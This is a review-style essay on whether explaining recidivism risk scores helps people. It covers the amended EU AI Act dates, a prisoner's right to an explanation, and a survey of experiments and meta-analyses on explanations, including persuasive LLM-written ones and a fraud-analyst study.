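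In July 2026, the EU changed the AI Act's timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended dates. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the delay for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing the risk of reoffending.

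| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on crime prediction based solely on profiling (Article 5) | In application since 2 February 2025 |
| Classification of reoffending tools as high-risk (Article 6 and Annex III) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | In application since 2 August 2026, but dependent on the postponed classification |

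The last row leaves it unclear whether prisoners can already request an explanation under Article 86. The amended timetable does not postpone the article, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. A court might therefore uphold a prisoner's request today or reject it as premature.

The deadline for RisCanvi could be later still. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then. Adopting one of the new formulas might count as such a change.

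Article 86 is also limited to decisions by whoever deploys the system. This should include a prison service that tightens someone's conditions, but perhaps not a judge who reads the score in a parole report. National law can also restrict the right to an explanation. And a prison could arguably comply by describing how the team used the score, without revealing any of the model's weights.

### An explanation that a prisoner can use

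Most experiments have tested whether explanations help the decision-maker. The strongest case for explaining a score to the person assessed does not depend on the results of those experiments.

Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation gives an ideal reasoner no new information, but it can help a prisoner point out errors in his case file. He may have finished a treatment course that nobody recorded, or no longer see the friends whom staff listed as criminal. If he learns which entries count against him, he can supply information that neither the judge nor the model has. The experiments with lay people could not detect this benefit because the people in their case descriptions had no chance to reply.

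There is also a fairness argument for giving people the chance to answer their risk scores, which Eric Loomis sought and did not get. Courts let defendants see the evidence against them without first asking for proof that this makes verdicts more accurate. If the state keeps someone in prison partly because of a score, that person should have the same chance to answer it, even if most challenges fail.

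One objection is that challenges take up staff time. Another is that prisoners who know the items might learn what to say in interviews. That could distort answers about attitudes to crime or plans for the future, but it would not affect items about past convictions or escapes.

Neither feature lists nor counterfactuals fully meet the need. Suppose a formula gives a prisoner 5 points for a history of violence, 3 for a drug problem, 2 for having no plans and 2 for hostility. His total is 12, and high risk starts at 10. He accepts the first two entries but disputes the others, because he has a job offer and disagrees with a psychologist's view that he is hostile. Correcting only one disputed entry would leave him at 10, still high risk, but correcting both would bring him down to 8.

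A list of only the two largest feature contributions would omit both entries he disputes. A full list would include them, but without the threshold he couldn't tell that correcting both would be enough. Counterfactuals that changed one fact at a time would correctly show that he would not be high risk without his drug problem, or without his violent history, but this wouldn't help him.

The prisoner needs every answer on his form, the points for each, the threshold, and the right to have staff recalculate the score with his corrections. The recalculation is a counterfactual that the prisoner chooses. It would also show whether an error mattered, which Glenn Rodríguez needed to show. If the points formula were published, as the PSA's is, the prisoner or his lawyer could calculate the score themselves.

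The prisoner would need more than the formula for some challenges. To dispute the entry for hostility, he would have to see the notes behind it and perhaps get a second opinion, especially if staff adjust such answers to reach a score they think is right. His own points also would not show him that an equally accurate formula would have given him a lower rating. The lowest-risk policy would address that problem without requiring him to know about it.

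Even a complete explanation of the score may leave out the reasons that decided the case. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of several cases in which a team lowered a high RisCanvi score and justified the change, but prosecutors then used the original score to oppose the prisoner's release. A list of the facts that raised the score would have helped the prosecutors, but the prisoner needed the team's reasons for lowering it in order to answer them.

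## What the studies share, where they differ, and why explanations rarely raised accuracy

The table sets out seven studies in which people saw an explanation of a recidivism prediction. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Study | Participants | Tool's accuracy | Explanation | Told the outcomes? | Unexplained score for comparison? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, 2019 | 1,156 lay people | AUC 0.66 | Facts that raised or lowered the score | Only in a separate group | Yes | No significant gain |
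| Alufaisan and colleagues, 2020 | 150 lay people | 69% right | Anchors | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Wang and Yin, 2021 | 782 lay people | – | Four kinds | – | Yes | Feature contribution helped people calibrate their trust |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 1,296 lay people per dataset | 66–68% right, 55–56% for young defendants | Coloured facts, or controls for changing them | – | No | No significant difference between groups |
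| Yacoby and colleagues, 2022 | 8 judges | No real outcomes | Counterfactuals | No | Yes, the same judge's earlier decision | Judges generally ignored the explanations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023 | 559 lay people | AUC 0.68 | SHAP lists or counterfactuals | No | Yes | No significant overall gain, but one benefit when the tool was wrong |
| Daish and colleagues, 2026 | 48 lay people | 50% right, by design | Chart of the AI's supposed bias | – | Yes | Accuracy about 60% with or without the chart |

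Five of the studies compared how lay people used scores with and without explanations, and only Wang and Yin found an explanation that clearly helped people judge when to rely on the tool. That may be because people could see from the feature contributions which cases were close, which they couldn't tell from a yes-or-no prediction alone. Alufaisan and colleagues also used yes-or-no predictions, but their anchor explanations didn't show how close a case was.

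### Pooled results from other tasks

Experiments on other subjects show much the same pattern. Schemmer and colleagues found 33 articles that measured how well people did with AI help, nine of which reported enough detail to pool. Eleven comparisons were between predictions with and without explanations. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). If scores vary as much as they did in Alufaisan and colleagues' unaided recidivism group, that is a gain of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.8.

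The recidivism comparison from Alufaisan and colleagues, whose published figures conflict, was the most negative of the 11 results. If all 11 were weighted equally, leaving this one out would raise the average to about 0.13, which would not change the conclusion. Haag's more recent estimate was 0.09.

Some explanations can work even when the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. They also found that people given predictions with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.59 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction itself.

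In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results to study the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The type of task and how good the person and the AI each were helped predict whether the combination beat both.

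In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, and to update the results as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

In this newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. They also excluded simple predictive models, the kind that most risk tools use.

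### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction in a fluent paragraph, which may be easier to understand than a list of SHAP values. The main finding so far is that such paragraphs make people more likely to accept the prediction.

Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and whether students would pass a class, then explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Much of the extra agreement seems to have occurred when the AI was wrong. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, though that difference could be due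 to chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that showed people the AI's prediction, then an explanation, and recorded their answers at each stage. Some of the explanations came from a language model. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

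The largest study with experienced evaluators, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health challenge should advance. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus written reasons.

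AI help, with or without written reasons, made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The reasons made no difference to how screeners applied objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible to this as everyone else.

Later versions of the study add a measure of quality. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues report that screeners did better with AI than without it, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes another version, which concludes that only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. The reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They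 also reduced what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects bad advice.

This study used a panel's opinion as the standard, whereas a recidivism prediction can be compared with a later arrest. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well out of date. Following a better model's advice would do less harm in many tasks, but perhaps not in recidivism prediction, because a short criminal record limits how accurate any model can be.

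Researchers have several ideas about why explanations rarely improve accuracy. Each predicts a different pattern of successes and failures, so the experiments can help distinguish between them.

### Explanations that repeat the case file

A SHAP list or an anchor consists of facts the participant can already read. If this is why explanations fail, they should work better when they supply new information, such as what happened in similar cases.

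Some results from other tasks fit this prediction. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments on text. In one, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations added little to what people already knew about the answer, and accuracy barely improved. In the other, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three explanations reliably helped.

Kenny and colleagues summarise a study by Valerie Chen and others that compared two kinds of explanation on two tasks. Showing people similar cases improved their performance, but highlighting the most important inputs did not. According to their summary, the control group had no AI, so the improvement may come partly from the AI's prediction. The difference between the two explanation groups is still informative because both had the AI's advice.

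By contrast, feature contribution did better than similar cases in Wang and Yin's recidivism results, even though it mostly repeats the defendant's record. It also shows how much weight the model gives each fact.

Repeating facts could also help people who use them badly. Guo and colleagues estimate that better use of the information in the texts could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. Lin and colleagues' participants did no better with ten risk factors than with a short description, although a statistical model did. Since people could have used the facts much better, repetition alone can't account for the null results. The lists also didn't show people how to weigh the facts.

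### Answers that nobody can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argue that an explanation can help people outperform an AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). A line showing the route through a maze lets anyone check a program's solution in seconds, but nothing in a defendant's file can confirm a prediction that he will be arrested next year.

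On this view, explanations should help with puzzles and photographs but not with forecasts, and the recidivism results largely fit. By contrast, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on a nutrition task. People judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The advice came with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. People were better at spotting the AI's mistakes with the pictures, perhaps because they could compare the meals for themselves, but they trusted and preferred the lists.

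Highlighted words cannot prove that a hotel review is fake, but in the hotel-review experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, the AI was so much more accurate than people that an explanation could help just by persuading them to defer to it. The experiment is not an exception to Fok and Weld's argument, which is about people doing better than the AI, because the participants did not do better.

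The law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' own study are harder to reconcile with it. The correct answer to such a question follows from the text, and experts wrote some of the explanations, yet people did no better with them than with a display of the AI's confidence. Checking an argument may take nearly as much effort as working out the answer, so an explanation that makes verification possible may not make it much easier.

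People using risk scores can at least check the inputs against the court file. Participants in the lay experiments had no second record to compare with the description of each defendant, so the results do not show whether explanations help people catch input errors.

### Readers who skip the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of thinking where they can, even in medical diagnosis. If people are neglecting explanations, then explanations should improve decisions once something makes people pay attention to them.

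Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by having people decide before they saw the AI's advice. According to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, deciding first reduced over-reliance more than an ordinary explanation did. It also lowered people's reported trust in the AI.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. They asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Half the participants made their own prediction before seeing the advice, and half of each group saw an explanation. Those who predicted first followed wrong advice significantly more often, and explanations made no significant difference. The explanations listed the three facts that best supported each prediction, whether it was right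 or wrong, so even a careful reader would have found little reason to doubt it.

Other experiments suggest that paying attention to explanations is not enough to improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word, and participants could not answer until the text was complete. Participants spent longer on Liu and colleagues' interactive version than on the static one. Neither approach significantly improved accuracy. The anchors in Alufaisan and colleagues' study did not noticeably slow people down, so accuracy may have failed to improve partly because participants ignored them.

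Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, used data from loan and hiring tasks to test whether people who enjoy effortful thinking benefit most from explanations, as they should if lack of effort is the problem. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, these people were more likely to copy the mistake if they saw a list of feature contributions than if they saw a general account of the model. The opposite was true of other people. The finding rests on only 133 decisions (p = 0.041), and no group saw a prediction without an explanation, but it does not support the idea that explanations work for anyone willing to think.

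In the MIT study, screeners who clicked more while considering certain AI recommendations to reject an entry also overrode those recommendations more often, particularly when the AI gave reasons. This could mean that close reading makes people more critical, or equally that people who already doubt a recommendation look at it for longer.

### Tools that are too good to override

Bansal and colleagues blame the choice of tasks for many of the disappointing results. If people rarely beat a tool because it is far more accurate than they are, they should beat it more often when the gap in accuracy is smaller.

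To test this, the researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People using the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition. But explanations did not significantly increase this gain, even when the system explained the alternative answer whenever it was unsure. A large accuracy gap between people and a tool can therefore explain why people using the tool fail to beat it, but not why explanations fail to help them.

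It fits the recidivism experiments poorly in any case. In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, the tool was only about five percentage points more accurate than unaided people. For the young defendants in Liu and colleagues' study, the tool and unaided people were about equally accurate.

A small gap does have another consequence, because it usually leaves less to gain from deference. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow every prediction, right or wrong. If the tool is right with probability p, the reliance formula gives

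change in accuracy = 10 × (2p − 1) percentage points.

For a tool that is right 87% of the time, as on the hotel reviews, accuracy would rise by 7.4 points. For one that is right 69% of the time, as in the recidivism task, it would rise by 3.8 points, which an experiment with 50 people per group would probably not detect. With Daish and colleagues' AI, which was right half the time, accuracy would not rise. The same persuasive explanation could therefore seem to succeed in one task and fail in another.

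To improve their decisions by correcting the tool, people need knowledge that the tool lacks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a task on which people and the AI performed comparably. Showing the AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. The researchers suggest that improvement may also depend on whether people have enough knowledge of their own to correct the AI's errors.

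The best explanation of the recidivism results is probably that participants had nearly the same facts as the tool and no way to check its forecast. An explanation could show them why the tool made a prediction but gave them little reason to think that particular prediction was wrong. Inattention probably made matters worse in some studies, but the null results persisted when people spent more time on the explanations.

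### Ten seconds per case

Most of these results come from online crowdworkers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that most studies in the field also recruited crowdworkers.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found that lay people asked to predict rearrests judged most cases in under ten seconds. That is barely enough time to read a description, let alone weigh an explanation against it. A null result from people working at this speed is weak evidence about a judge who spends several minutes on a file.

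Their participants also often predicted a rearrest when they estimated its probability at well below 50%. Experiments that count only yes-or-no answers can therefore miss improvements in people's estimates. Suppose someone answers yes whenever the risk seems to be above 30%. If an explanation lowers their estimate from 60% to 40% for a defendant who is not rearrested, the estimate has improved, but the answer is still yes and still wrong. Green and Chen, and Ibrahim and colleagues, avoided this problem by scoring estimates of risk, and they too found no overall gain from explanations.

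Fogliato and his co-authors found that the laboratory also differs from the court because judges' decisions depend partly on matters unrelated to the chance of rearrest.

There is some evidence that crowdworkers are poor stand-ins for other users. In *AutoAnalysis*, they gained less from AI than other participants did. But that comparison concerns AI help in general rather than explanations, and the MIT study found that reasons swayed both experts and non-experts. Testing professionals instead of crowdworkers would not necessarily produce better results for explanations.

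### Fraud analysts and a more realistic test

Two experiments on credit card fraud show how much the set-up can matter. Both used the same three professional analysts, who review suspicious purchases for an online shop. Jesus and colleagues (2021) concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found no such benefit.

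In the first experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, but the second used the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now send doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also increased each condition to 500 purchases and added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing randomly chosen facts and the other irrelevant details such as the seconds in a timestamp.

The most important change was in how they measured success. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some cost the shop more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that blocking an honest $100 purchase costs it $80, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. They added up these losses and divided the total by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

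| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and fraud score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random facts | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
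| Score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score alone made analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce losses. Analysts blocked fewer honest purchases, but they caught about the same share of frauds, and missing a fraud cost more than blocking an honest purchase. None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or losses compared with the score alone, and two of the three significantly slowed analysts down. Even so, analysts more often said they were sure of their decisions when they had a real explanation.

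The experiment had only three analysts, so it can't show how professionals in general would respond. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with the sham explanations last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Because the researchers changed so much at once, it is unclear which change removed the benefit.

The comparison is still a reason for caution about the recidivism experiments, several of which also used an even split of outcomes and counted both kinds of mistake equally. A court that considers an unnecessary detention worse than a missed reoffender, or the reverse, could draw a different conclusion from the same data. More realistic experiments might also favour explanations, since real cases include data errors and facts that the tool lacks. None of the experiments with lay participants included both. A better test would give participants court files,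 some with a discrepancy or a good excuse for a missed hearing, and randomly assign who sees an explanation with the score.
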